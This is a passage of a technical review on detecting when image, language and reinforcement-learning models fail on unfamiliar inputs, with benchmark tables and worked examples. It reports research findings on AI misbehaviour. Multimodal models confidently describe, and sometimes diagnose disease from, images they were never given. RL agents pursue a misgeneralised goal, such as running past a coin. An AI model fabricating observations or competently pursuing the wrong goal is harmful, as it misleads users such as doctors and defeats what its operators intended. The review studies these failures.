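*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 ImageNet networks, using eight collections of new-class or artificial images. It measured how well each detector's score separated these unfamiliar images from familiar images the network classified correctly and, separately, from familiar images it misclassified. It also measured how well each score separated correct from incorrect answers on familiar images. The table gives the AUROC for three scores, averaged over the networks.

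| Score | Unfamiliar images vs right answers | Unfamiliar images vs wrong answers | Wrong vs right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| GRAM | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

GRAM, which uses statistics from many layers of the network, recognised unfamiliar images well but was no better than guessing at finding errors on familiar ones. Krumpl and colleagues count this as a strength, because a pure detector of unfamiliar inputs should treat all familiar images alike, but it is a serious weakness for failure prediction. The low value of 0.68 for confidence matters less for failure prediction, because a system meant to avoid errors should reject both unfamiliar images and wrong answers.

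Gogulapati found a smaller gap on CIFAR-10 with a network that was 93% accurate. Confidence detected errors on familiar images with an AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.82 for distance to the average features of the predicted class. Combining this distance with confidence and another measure of uncertainty gave 0.88, so adding the distance made the forecast worse. The study used one network and a deliberately simple distance, so a better distance might worsen the forecast less.

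*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared 22 scores, including several newer than Jaeger's benchmark. Scores based on class probabilities were still the best at finding errors on familiar images, for both convolutional networks and vision transformers.

Which scores best detected new classes depended on the network and on how different those classes were from the training classes. With convolutional networks, the energy score and the largest logit did well when the new classes were similar to the training classes, and scores based on the geometry of the features became more competitive when they were very different. With vision transformers, the best scores mostly measured the error left after reconstructing the features from a few main directions of variation.

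Results on medical images are also mixed. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier cite one medical benchmark in which no score beat simple confidence across all sources of failure, and another in which feature-based scores did best. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) reports that elaborate scores have rarely beaten simple ones at finding errors.

### Choosing a detector by the wrong test

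The detector that best recognises unfamiliar inputs may not be the best at finding errors. When Guérin and colleagues compared six detectors, the rankings depended on whether the detectors had to find unfamiliar images or the network's errors. Outside-the-Box, which draws boxes around the training features, had the highest recall for errors but not for unfamiliar images. The benefits of ReAct, which limits unusually large feature values before computing another score, were clearest when the task was to find errors. Every detector except Outside-the-Box, which needs no threshold, was tested at the threshold that gave it the best balance of precision and recall. An engineer who had to choose a threshold in advance would probably get worse results.

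Averly and Chao tested how well five scores found the errors of the particular network in use. Confidence was the best on familiar ImageNet images with every network, and generally the best on four sets of shifted images. No score was clearly best on new classes.

Averly and Chao also changed how the threshold is set. Researchers usually choose a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar inputs, whether or not the model gets them right. Suppose a model gets 940 of 1,000 familiar images right. Accepting 950 of them means accepting at least 10 errors, even if the detector ranks every correct image above every error. Averly and Chao instead accept 95% of the images that the model gets right, or 893 in this example. This allows a stricter threshold, and with a standard ImageNet network it helped all five scores reject more new-class images. Confidence improved the most and matched the more advanced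 scores. Its reported weakness on new classes is therefore partly due to the usual threshold, which requires detectors to accept some of the model's mistakes.

### Does a missed shift matter if the answer is right?

Li, Lu and colleagues argue that these methods can't reliably detect unfamiliar inputs, because a classifier learns only what it needs to separate its own classes. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and showed it dogs. The dogs' features overlapped heavily with the cats', and Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from familiar images with an AUROC of only 0.54.

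They estimated the best that any feature-based method could do by training an oracle on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images. A real detector would not have the unfamiliar images to train on. The oracle still made errors on difficult collections, and on one of these it fell more than 5% short of a perfect AUROC even with the largest network they tested. The oracle was a linear classifier, so a more flexible one might do better, but it would also need examples of the unfamiliar images.

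Scores based on logits often missed unfamiliar images too. Li, Lu and colleagues tested four such scores on 14 ImageNet networks, with thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images. On average, the scores also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar images.

How much these misses matter depends on the kind of shift. The unfamiliar collections in their ImageNet experiments, such as pictures of textures, contain only classes the model wasn't trained on, so the model misclassifies every missed image. Confidence is a poor safeguard against these errors, even though it predicts errors well on familiar images.

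Failing to flag a shifted image of a known class can be harmless or even desirable. Averly and Chao used the model's confidence to reject images from ImageNet-R, which contains paintings and other renditions, again with a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images.

| Network | Accuracy on ImageNet-R | Share of ImageNet-R images accepted |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, trained on ImageNet | 36% | 72% |
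| CLIP with a ResNet50 | 61% | 92% |
| CLIP with a ViT-L/14 | 88% | 96% |

Confidence looks worst as a shift detector with the strongest network, where it misses 96% of the images, but most of those misses are harmless because the network gets 88% of the images right. Misses are a real problem with the weakest network, where confidence accepts 72% of the images. That network gets only 36% of all the images right, so at least half of the accepted answers must be wrong.

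Li, Lu and colleagues report that uncertainty scores for a model trained on one collection of sentence pairs failed to flag over 95% of the pairs from another collection, SNLI. Both collections use the same three labels for whether one sentence follows from another, so the model could have labeled many of the unflagged pairs correctly.

### Better detection can make the model worse

*Outlier exposure* trains a classifier on its usual images and also trains it to give every class the same probability on a collection of unrelated images. When Li, Lu and colleagues tried it on CIFAR-10, it improved detection on most collections of new classes, though not on handwritten digits. However, it reduced the network's accuracy on shifted images of known classes by more than 10 percentage points.

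Suppose a network classifies 800 of 1,000 blurred photographs correctly, and outlier exposure lowers this to 700. Errors rise from 200 to 300, so a detector has to reject 100 of them to bring accepted errors back to 200. It will probably also reject some of the 700 correct answers. Outlier exposure might still be worthwhile if new classes are common and dangerous and blurred photographs are rare.

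Adding an "anything else" class to the network has a similar limitation. A network trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else", learned to reject bottles and cans. It did poorly on hamsters and mice, which were more like its known classes than like cups.

### The training recipe changes which detector works

A more accurate classifier is not always a better basis for detecting unfamiliar inputs, although researchers often assume it is. Krumpl and colleagues kept the network's design and training images fixed and varied only the training method. Their baseline network was 76% accurate on ImageNet. Detection improved with accuracy among networks less accurate than the baseline (rank correlation 0.38), but not among those at or above the baseline's accuracy (−0.08). The second correlation is too weak to show that accuracy itself does much harm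 to detection.

Some modern training methods blend pairs of images or cut and paste parts of them. Krumpl and colleagues found that these methods compressed the features and narrowed the range of the largest logits, which made familiar and unfamiliar images harder to tell apart. Performance fell most for ReAct and a related detector called SCALE, since both depend on the pattern of large feature values in a conventionally trained network. GRAM's performance changed very little.

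The type of unfamiliar image explained 34% of the variation in AUROC. The pairing of network and detector explained 21%, far more than the network or the detector did alone. A detector that ranks first when benchmarked on one network may therefore do badly on another with the same design.

Errors on known classes follow a similar pattern. Averly and Chao found that errors were usually easier to detect in more accurate networks, on both familiar and shifted images. An exception was a ResNet50 trained with a newer recipe. It was more accurate than many of the others, but its errors on familiar images were harder to separate from its right answers. They suspect that some training tricks make a network more overconfident.

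Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tried to choose detectors by examining the network alone, predicting a shortlist of good ones from how tightly the network's features cluster by class. This worked well when they moved from one type of convolutional network to another, but a random shortlist of the same size did about as well on 47 ImageNet networks and on vision transformers.

### Combining confidence with a detector

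Confidence and feature distance can catch different errors because the logits use only part of the information in the features. *CORE* notes that the last layer computes the logits by multiplying the features by a matrix of weights, so the features can change in some directions without affecting the logits. An animal of a new class might get a confident answer because it has the features that separate cats from trucks, yet be unusual in a direction that the last layer ignores. A feature distance could detect this, but it could also raise a false alarm if a harmless change in lighting moved the features in such a direction.

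Combining the two kinds of score into one number hasn't worked reliably. Li, Lu and colleagues found that adding the Mahalanobis score to confidence helped for some networks and datasets but not for others. A more careful combination called SIRC adjusts confidence using a second signal from the features. *VOLTA* describes SIRC as consistently matching or beating confidence, but in experiments by Li, Sha and colleagues, it beat confidence on CIFAR-100 and was slightly worse on ImageNet.

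Li, Sha and colleagues keep the two scores separate and give each its own threshold. They test this on a mix of familiar images and images of new classes, and count an accepted answer as an error if the image shows a new class or if the network misclassified a familiar image. New classes are "near" if they resemble the training images and "far" if they look very different. The table shows AURC × 1,000 with confidence alone and with Mahalanobis distance as a second score.

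| Network and familiar images | Near: confidence alone | Near: both scores | Far: confidence alone | Far: both scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 202.4 | 201.8 | 367.6 | 355.1 |
| DeiT-B, ImageNet | 241.4 | 226.2 | 98.1 | 77.3 |
| DINOv3, ImageNet | 168.3 | 154.6 | 48.1 | 40.4 |

On CIFAR-100 the second score hardly helped with near classes. Adding GRAM, used here in place of Mahalanobis distance, cut AURC by less than 1% for near classes and by 15% for far ones, to 313.1. Li, Sha and colleagues conclude that detectors add only marginal benefits for near classes, but their ImageNet results are somewhat better. With DINOv3, a large vision transformer, adding ReAct cut AURC by 13% for near classes and 18% for far ones.

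The same distance is much less useful as a replacement for confidence. On CIFAR-100, Mahalanobis distance alone had an AURC of 339.5 with near classes and 464.7 with far ones, both much worse than confidence alone. Some other scores, such as ReAct at 336.0, beat confidence with far classes.

These tables overstate the benefit of a second score. For each level of coverage, Li, Sha and colleagues choose the pair of thresholds that gives the lowest error rate on the test images themselves. One option is to set the detector's threshold so low that it rejects nothing, so that only confidence determines which images are rejected. Using two scores therefore can't do worse than using confidence alone in this test, even if the second score is useless.

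Choosing the thresholds on other images makes the check fairer. Li, Sha and colleagues chose them using CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 as new classes, then tested them with handwritten digits as new classes. The table gives F1, on a scale of 0 to 100, for accepting right answers and rejecting everything else.

| Rule | Thresholds chosen in advance | Best thresholds for the test images |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence alone | 24.4 | 27.2 |
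| ReAct alone | 24.9 | 30.3 |
| Both scores | 26.0 | 31.9 |

The two scores together still did best, beating ReAct by 1.1 points and confidence by 1.6. But they lost 5.9 points because their thresholds came from the wrong kind of new class, so choosing good thresholds mattered more than adding a second score.

In some tests, improving the network itself helped more than adding a detector. Li, Sha and colleagues developed a training method that raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 77% to 82%. With confidence alone, this method lowered AURC for near classes from 202.4 to 173.5, a larger drop than any detector produced when added to the original network. For far classes, it lowered AURC from 367.6 to 314.0, about as much as adding GRAM had. Adding nearest-neighbour distance to the improved network lowered AURC for far classes to 252.9 but left it at 173.5 for near classes.

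## How can a model succeed on inputs it should not be able to handle?

When a detector flags an input that the model gets right, the flag is a false alarm. Whether to expect more false alarms depends on why the model succeeded. A model that has learned the right rule may stay accurate far from its training data, while one that benefits from a quirk of the test set may fail on the next unfamiliar dataset, even if both have the same test accuracy.

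### The features are still familiar

A model may ignore whatever makes an input look new, as the hospital's model would if it gave no weight to patients' telephone numbers.

Neural networks can similarly learn to ignore some differences between inputs. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang et al., 2020) suggests that pretraining on large unlabelled datasets could give similar representations to inputs with similar meanings. The representations of some unfamiliar inputs would then fall within the training range.

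Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and it produced much the same features for dogs as for cats. It couldn't classify them as dogs, but if the task had only been to tell animals from vehicles, this overlap would probably have led to the right answer.

One way to check for familiar features is to measure what share of an input's feature vector lies in the directions that the next layer's weights respond to most. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that this share fell as digits and photographs became more distorted. A large share suggests that the features are still familiar, but the dogs show that familiar features don't guarantee a right answer.

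A simpler test is to change only the part of the input that looks new. If a classifier recognises a dog against a dark background, we can replace the background with grass and then a beach to see whether the answer stays the same. If it does, the classifier will probably succeed with other backgrounds too, but it may still fail on a dog whose hood hides its face.

### The model's assumptions match the true function

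Many neural networks are built from a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Its graph has one bend, at zero, and is straight on either side. A network with one input adds up many shifted and stretched copies of this function, so its output is a straight line beyond the last bend.

Suppose we have training examples at x = 0, 1, 2 and 3. One small network learns to double x and another learns to square it:

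doubling network: 2·ReLU(x)

squaring network: ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(x − 1) + 2·ReLU(x − 2)

Both are exactly right on all four training examples.

| x | True value of 2x | Doubling network | True value of x² | Squaring network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 5 | 5 | 6.25 | 6.5 |
| 4 | 8 | 8 | 16 | 14 |
| 10 | 20 | 20 | 100 | 44 |
| 20 | 40 | 40 | 400 | 94 |

A detector based on distance would give x = 10 the same score in both tasks, but one network has no error there and the other is off by 56.

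A ReLU network's output must eventually become a straight line along any direction from the origin, and Xu and colleagues showed that this happens close to the training data. For very wide two-layer networks, they proved that the slope approaches a constant, and that the remaining difference shrinks in inverse proportion to the distance. In experiments with networks of many depths and widths, straight lines explained more than 99% of the variation in predictions outside the training range. These networks extrapolated linear functions well but did badly on quadratics, cosines and square roots.

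A network needs the right training data to extrapolate even a linear function. At x = −5 the doubling network gives 0 instead of −10, because its training data included no negative numbers. A negative training example would rule this network out, and adding the term −2·ReLU(−x) would correct it. Xu and colleagues proved that a very wide network learns a linear function everywhere if it has enough training data and the data cover every direction from the origin. When they restricted some inputs to one sign, or held one input constant, the errors outside the training range were much larger. They suggest that photographs can have similar gaps, for example if camels appear only in deserts.

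Other networks have different built-in assumptions. Xu and colleagues found that networks with the S-shaped tanh function as their activation extrapolated tanh well but not other functions. Two-layer networks with a squaring activation extrapolated quadratics, but four-layer ones didn't, because the extra layers produce higher powers.

Researchers can also compute the nonlinear part of a task outside the network. Xu and colleagues trained networks to predict how objects move under gravity. The networks extrapolated poorly to unseen masses and distances, but did better when the researchers calculated the pull between each pair of objects and supplied it as an input. This added no information, but it left only nearly linear steps for the network to learn.

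We can test for this kind of match by checking predictions at several distances and in several directions. If the assumptions match the true function, the error should stay small throughout, as long as the true function keeps its form. A single test at x = 4 would be less informative, because the squaring network is off by only 2 there.

### Known parts in a new combination

A map with a thousand towns may look nothing like the ten-town maps in a training set, but finding the shortest route uses the same step on both. A standard method repeatedly updates each town's distance from the start:

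distance to u = the smallest value, over u's neighbours v, of (distance to v + length of the road from v to u).

If one neighbour of u is 3 km from the start and 4 km from u, and another is 5 km from the start and 1 km from u, then the distance from the start to u is 6 km, the smaller of 3 + 4 and 5 + 1. A larger map needs more repetitions of this step.

A graph neural network similarly applies the same small learned network at every town. If its designers have it take the minimum over neighbours, the learned part only has to add two numbers. Addition is linear, so a ReLU network can extrapolate it. If they have it sum the neighbours' values instead, the learned part must produce the effect of a minimum, which is not linear.

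Xu and colleagues found that both designs could do well on maps like those in training, but the one that takes the minimum did much better on unfamiliar maps. Ordinary test accuracy is therefore not enough to tell which design will extrapolate. The training maps also matter. In a related task, networks had to find the largest number of roads that meet at any town. Those trained only on rings of towns had higher errors, probably because every town on a ring has exactly two roads.

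Something similar may explain part of the materials models' success, described earlier, on compounds of an element missing from training. Recent evidence also comes from *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents in a maze to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. They then trained some of the agents a second time with a different object.

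Brown and Young tested each agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, which combined four colours with six shapes. One colour and two of the shapes were absent from training. Brown and Young scored each object by how strongly the agent favoured it. In 90% of the pairs not used to fit the scores, they correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. The agents tended to pursue objects that shared features with their training goal, and shape usually mattered more than colour, so their behaviour with a new combination was fairly predictable from its colour and shape. But training had never settled whether a blue cross or a red ring was the better substitute for a red cross, so an agent's choice between them could be predictable without being correct.

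We can test for recombination by changing the combination and the parts separately. A route-finding network that relies on recombination should keep working on longer routes, but it may fail on a map with one-way streets if the training maps had none.

### Shortcuts

A *shortcut* is a cue that correlates with the right answer in a particular dataset but doesn't make it right. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) mention a skin cancer classifier that relied on rulers in the photographs. Dermatologists had put the rulers there because they already suspected cancer.

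**Scattered pixels.** Carter and colleagues looked for less visible cues in CIFAR-10. From each photograph, they repeatedly removed the pixel whose removal least reduced the network's confidence in its answer, until only 5% (about 51 of 1,024) were left. They tested the original network on these pixels and trained new networks on them. For comparison, they kept a random 5% of the pixels. The table gives the accuracy of one type of network, ResNet18.

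| Pixels kept | Network trained on full images | Network trained on the same kind of pixels |
|---|---|---|
| All | 95.2% | 95.2% |
| 5%, chosen by removal | 94.8% | 95.0% |
| 5%, chosen at random | 10.1% | 51.3% |

Four people who tried to classify photographs from the chosen pixels were right only 19% of the time. On ImageNet, a network trained on a chosen 10% of the pixels was 71% accurate, compared with about 77% for a network that used full images. The pixels that were enough for a confident answer were often near the border of the photograph. In a photograph of a pizza, they were mostly on the plate and the table.

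The 95% figure may exaggerate how much the chosen pixels reveal about the object. The original network's answer guided the choice of pixels, so their positions could encode that answer, and a new network could learn to read it. Another ResNet18, trained on full images, was only 26% accurate on pixels chosen for the original network. The random pixels don't have this problem, and the 51% accuracy on them, compared with 10% for guessing, shows that a few scattered pixels contain a lot of information about the class.

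These pixel sets might also help predict errors. Carter and colleagues found that networks needed fewer pixels to reach a given confidence on photographs they misclassified than on ones they classified correctly. This held for both ordinary and corrupted photographs.

In natural language inference, a model must decide whether one sentence, the premise, implies a second sentence, the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses without the premises. It was right on 67% of SNLI, a standard dataset, where always giving the most common answer would be right on 34%. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) reports that such classifiers did significantly better than always giving the most common answer on six of ten datasets.

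The cues came from the way people wrote the hypotheses. To contradict a premise, they often added a word such as "nobody" or "no". To write something that followed from it, they used more general words, such as "animal" instead of "dog". Hypotheses that neither contradicted nor followed from the premise tended to be longer.

Gururangan and colleagues then split the test set into easy examples, which the hypothesis-only classifier had labeled correctly, and hard examples, which it had labeled incorrectly. The best full model they tested was 93.4% accurate on the easy examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. They conclude that such models rely heavily on the cues. But the full model must be using something else to get most of the hard examples right, since the hypothesis-only classifier got them all wrong.

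**Missing images.** Recent models that accept images and text can often answer questions about an image they haven't been given. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models of late 2025 on six benchmarks. Without the images, the models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy on average. The table gives results for GPT-5.1 on three of the benchmarks. The last column covers only questions that GPT-5.1 and two other models had all failed to answer correctly without the image.

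| Benchmark | Random guessing | Without images | With images | With images, filtered questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 20% | 43.8% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 20% | 43.9% | 65.5% | 41.1% |
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | 25% | 47.9% | 76.0% | 67.1% |

Part of the retained accuracy could come from random guessing. On MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 kept 71% of its accuracy without images, but guessing would keep 33% of it. Another of the six benchmarks consists of yes-or-no questions, where guessing is right half the time.

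The last column shows that GPT-5.1 does use the images in MMMU-Pro, because it answered two-thirds of the questions that all three models had got wrong without them. The 15.4% on MicroVQA is harder to interpret because it is below chance. This may be because the filter removed every question that any of the three models had guessed correctly and kept those where the most likely guess is wrong. Asadi and colleagues warn against treating the filtered scores as absolute measures.

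A small text-only model, trained on questions about chest X-rays with the X-rays removed, beat all the leading models on a held-out test and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. It should also do well on other questions written in the same way, but when a doctor simply asks what an X-ray shows, the wording contains no cues to the answer.

Training can produce a model that ignores images because, according to *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), such a model can have nearly as low a training loss as one that uses them. More data of the same kind would not distinguish the two models. When the image is missing, a model that ignores images in effect answers as if it had seen the most likely image for the question. In the paper, images raised accuracy by 1 to 77 percentage points, depending on the subject, so a model's success without images in one subject is weak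 evidence that it will succeed without them in another.

Answering questions about a missing image can be dangerous outside a benchmark. When Asadi and colleagues asked about images they had not supplied, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. When the missing images were medical, one model often diagnosed serious disease, such as melanoma or a heart attack. If an upload failed, a doctor might receive such a diagnosis without warning that the image was missing.

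### A good guess

Some right answers need no information from the input at all. Kang and colleagues found that as inputs become more unfamiliar, a network's output often moves towards the *optimal constant solution*, the single output that would give the lowest average training loss if the network had to give the same output every time:

c* = the value of c that minimises [loss(c, y₁) + … + loss(c, yₙ)] / n.

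For an ordinary classifier, this is the share of each class in the training data.

Suppose 10% of a hospital's training patients are ill, and the last step of its network computes the logit for illness as 3h − 2.2, where h is a feature. A patient with h = 2 has a logit of 3.8, which means a 98% predicted chance of illness. If an unfamiliar input shrinks h to 0, the logit is −2.2 and the predicted chance is 10%, the same as the rate of illness in training.

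Kang and colleagues observed both halves of this process in real networks. Unfamiliar inputs matched the directions of the weights less well, so the signal shrank from layer to layer, and the remaining constant terms produced an output close to the optimal constant output. Outputs moved towards this constant in tests on eight datasets, including drawings, sketches and product reviews. They didn't always do so for adversarial images, and Kang and colleagues can't yet say exactly when the pattern will hold.

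A network that falls back on a constant prediction can look accurate if that prediction is the most common answer. If it predicts "healthy" for everyone, it is correct for 95% of patients at a hospital where 5% are ill, but only 40% at a clinic where 60% are ill, and it finds no ill patients at either. With ten equally common classes, falling back on the constant lowers the network's confidence instead of raising its accuracy, which helps explain why confidence often drops on unfamiliar images.

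We can use this tendency by choosing a training task whose constant output is cautious. Kang and colleagues set up a CIFAR-10 task that gave 1 point for a right answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. They trained a network to predict the points for each option. For a random photograph, naming any one class earns 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5 points on average, so the best constant choice is to decline.

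This network declined to answer more often as the photographs became noisier. An ordinary classifier kept answering and earned far fewer points, although the two had scored about the same on familiar photographs. Kang and colleagues found the same pattern on three other datasets. They don't claim the method is the best way to decide when to decline, but it requires no separate detector.

Language models can also guess correctly. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* (2025) examines outputs with a wrong final choice, wrong reasoning or both. On one set of true-or-false questions, about 96% of such outputs from Gemma had the right choice but wrong reasoning. Multiple-choice questions can also hide small mistakes, since a model whose calculation is slightly off may still get the right answer by picking the nearest option. Asking for a short written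 answer instead removes most of this help.

### Competent pursuit of the wrong target

An agent can keep its skills in a new setting but use them for the wrong purpose, which researchers call *goal misgeneralisation*. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agents usually ran past it to the end of the level.

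Such an agent succeeds on the unfamiliar levels if we score how well it avoids obstacles, but it usually fails if we score whether it collects the coin. A detector might flag the coin's new position, but we couldn't tell from the flag alone whether the agent would get stuck or run skilfully past the coin.

Agents sometimes collect a coin only because it lies in their path. Langosco and colleagues therefore measured how often agents touched an invisible coin. Agents trained with the coin always at the end of the level missed a visible coin somewhat less often than an invisible one, so they weren't ignoring the coin completely.

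Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents learned to collect the coin anywhere in the level even when its random positions in training were limited to the last 20%.

It is hard to predict which wrong target an agent will learn. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. Brown and Young usually found that shape mattered more, and they also found that goals learned early in training can persist after a later stage that doesn't reward them.

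Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why ordinary training can fail to correct a wrong target. Suppose a mouse must find cheese in a maze, and the cheese is in the top-left corner in 999 of 1,000 training levels. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.1% of the available reward, so changing its behaviour would barely increase its reward. In two of the three games they tested, agents pursued the wrong target unless it differed from the right one in at least about 10% of training levels. In the third, 1% was enough.

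They then tried methods that pick out training levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible reward. These methods usually found the rare informative levels and trained the agent on them more often. In the cheese game, all of them worked when only 1% of the original levels were informative. The methods were less reliable when the best possible reward was hard to estimate, and in one game the most flexible method did worse than ordinary training.

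A model can also fail at a task it is still able to do. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built a language model to answer as one of two characters. "Alice" answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and "Bob" did the reverse. They then rewarded the model for correct answers to questions labelled A. Its accuracy on those questions rose from 40% to 63%, but its accuracy on identical questions labelled B fell from 40% to zero, because it now always answered as Alice. The model had seen both labels in earlier training, so unfamiliarity can't explain the failure.

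### Telling the causes apart

Three tests help separate the causes. We can remove the part of the input that should determine the answer, compare the model with a trivial baseline such as always giving the most common answer, and retest the model under a different shift. The table shows the expected result of each test.

| Cause of success | Accuracy with the relevant part removed | Accuracy compared with the commonest answer | Accuracy under another shift |
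|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar features | falls | well above | holds if the model also ignores the new change |
| Matching assumptions | falls | well above | holds while the true function keeps its form |
| Known parts recombined | falls | well above | holds for new combinations, may fall with new parts |
| Shortcut | stays high | often well above | falls where the cue is missing |
| Good guess | stays high | about equal | follows how common the guessed answer is |

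Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions about X-rays from a new hospital with 84% accuracy. Always answering "no" would be 60% accurate, and the model is 80% accurate without the X-rays, so the images add only 4 points. The other 20 points probably come from the wording of the questions, so we should expect accuracy to fall at a third hospital where doctors word them differently. If removing the X-rays had instead cut accuracy to 60%, the model would probably be using them, and the next step would be to test it on X-rays from a different scanner.

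A drop in accuracy after parts of an input are removed is only limited evidence that the remaining parts lack useful information, because an input with missing parts is also unfamiliar to the model. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the network trained on full images did no better than guessing on random pixels, although a network trained on such pixels was 51% accurate. Testing the original model shows how well it can use the reduced inputs, but retraining on them is a better way to find out what information they contain.

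The instructions can also change a model's accuracy. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tried. A benchmark designer who used only this version of the test would underestimate how many questions a model can answer without the image.

A model may also do well on partial inputs by working out what is missing, rather than by using a shortcut. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 language models the answer options without the question. All of them beat random guessing, and GPT-5 was right on 56% of a set of school science questions. The models' written reasoning suggests that they often inferred the missing question. When a model tried this on the science questions, its reconstruction matched the real question 83% of the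 time if its answer was right and 9% if it was wrong. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer, and Balepur and colleagues treat it only as soft evidence.

Editing the answer options can reveal that a model relies on a simple cue. One question asked which item would best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat: a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle. Without seeing the question, a model correctly chose the engine because it was the only item not found in a kitchen. When researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the bottle.

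Retesting a model under another shift is useful only if the new data lack the suspected cue. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) tests classifiers that see only the hypothesis, not the premise, using datasets written by different language models. Classifiers trained on one of these datasets did much better on the others than on SNLI, which people wrote. Success on a second machine-written dataset would not rule out a shortcut, because both datasets may contain the same cues.

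## Does unfamiliarity predict failure in models trained on web-scale data?

Within a single task, language models usually do better on material that was common in their training text, but across different tasks, similarity to that text has predicted accuracy poorly. The probability a model assigns to its own words generally predicts errors in individual answers better than counts from the training text do. Confidence ratings in a model's written answers can be barely better than chance at predicting those errors.

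### What is outside a web-scale corpus?

A language model learns mainly by predicting the next *token*, a word or piece of a word, in a huge body of text called its *pretraining corpus*. The corpus of OLMo-2, a family of models with public training data, has about 4 trillion tokens, according to *QuCo-RAG* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2025).

In web-scale data, whether an input counts as new depends on the length of the text we search for. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, found that four corpora much smaller than web scale contained nearly all the words in their benchmarks, so almost no single word was new. Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, searched a corpus of 1.3 trillion tokens and often found no match for sequences of just five tokens. Almost any whole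 question written today would also have no match. A test based on single words would flag almost no inputs and one based on whole questions would flag nearly all of them, so neither could separate right answers from wrong ones.

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, point out that the developers of leading commercial models don't disclose their training data, which makes it very hard to measure how far a test question is from that data.

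Many recent models also go through reinforcement learning after pretraining. OpenAI used it to train o1, a 2024 model, to solve problems step by step before answering (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*). During this training, a model learns from its own attempts, which aren't in any corpus. A type of puzzle that is rare on the web may therefore be very familiar to the model.

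### Proxies for familiarity

Researchers use several stand-ins for distance from the training data.

| Proxy | What it measures | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | How improbable the text is under a language model | Token probabilities |
| Word-sequence overlap | How often short sequences from the input occur in the corpus | The corpus |
| Term frequency | How often a particular number or name occurs in the corpus | The corpus |
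| Embedding similarity | How close the input is to training documents in another model's representation | The corpus and a second model |

If a model gives the n tokens of a text the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

perplexity = exp(−[log p₁ + … + log pₙ] / n).

A text of four tokens with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4, the same as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Perplexity measures familiarity when it is calculated on the question, and confidence when it is calculated on the model's own answer.

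### Common numbers and likely answers

Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, tested GPT-J, an early open model, on simple arithmetic. They asked it to multiply numbers below 100 by numbers from 1 to 50, and counted how often each first number occurred in its pretraining corpus. With two solved examples in the prompt, GPT-J answered 36% of the multiplication problems correctly. Its accuracy was 78 percentage points higher on problems whose first number was among the most frequent tenth than on those whose first number was among the least frequent tenth. On addition problems, it was 88% accurate overall and the gap was 17 points.

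Some of this gap could exist because common numbers such as 10 and 20 are also easy to multiply. That explanation works less well for 23 and 24, where accuracy differed by more than 20 points. The gap almost disappeared when GPT-J converted decades to years, which only requires adding a zero to the end. A number's frequency may stop mattering once a model has learned a rule that works for every number.

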